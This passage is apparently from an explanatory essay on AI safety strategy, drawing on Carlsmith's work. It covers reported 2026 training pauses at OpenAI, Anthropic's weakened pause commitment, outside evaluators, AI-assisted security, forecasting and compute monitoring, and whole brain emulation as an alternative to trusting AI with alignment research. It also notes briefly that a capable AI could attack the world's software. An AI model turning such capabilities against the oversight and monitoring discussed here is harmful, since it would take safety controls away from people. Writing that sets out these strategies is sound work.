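OpenAI slowed down a little in 2026. *Path to Astra* says the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the 28th. A two-week halt to all AI development would add about 8% to a six-month period, and this pause covered only part of one company's work. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. The company said it was also pausing evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Models can't run experiments without tools, so such a pause also stops them from doing most alignment research.

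Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to do the same. Evaluators might help people notice that a model had become dangerous, but their presence doesn't slow development. Anthropic had already weakened its own commitment to pause. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer stop development for lack of adequate safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. That is understandable for a company that thinks its rivals would carry on regardless, but it means Anthropic wouldn't pause in a close race.

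AI could also lengthen the period by making the world harder to damage. In the example, better defences that doubled the danger threshold to 334 hours would add one doubling time, which is three months at the fastest rate and seven at the slowest. Carlsmith suggests that AI could work on computer security, forecasting, and ways of monitoring computing power through the chips. He expects this work to be easier for people to evaluate than alignment research, or at least than its conceptual part. Some of it may suit present models and so could start before there is an alignment MVP.

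Narrower work isn't always safer. An AI that can repair the world's software can also attack it, and Carlsmith warns that using AI militarily to enforce limits on AI development could be unusually dangerous. Forecasting looks more promising for a limited AI, because people can test forecasts against events and the AI doesn't have to act on them. Better evidence of danger might also persuade governments to slow development, which would help even if no AI could safely finish the research.

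Human enhancement would replace the trusted AI with people who are better at the research. Besides biological methods like the one Yudkowsky prefers, Carlsmith considers *whole brain emulation*, running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer. An emulated researcher could work quickly and in many copies, and would start with human values, so developers would not have to instil them.

Enhancement therefore avoids part of the circle, but it needs the most time of the three. Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, and Carlsmith expects that most versions of the plan would require people to hold back AI development considerably, even if AI helped build the technology. Human values also don't guarantee safety. If a researcher had a hidden grudge or a bad idea, a thousand copies of that researcher would all start with it.
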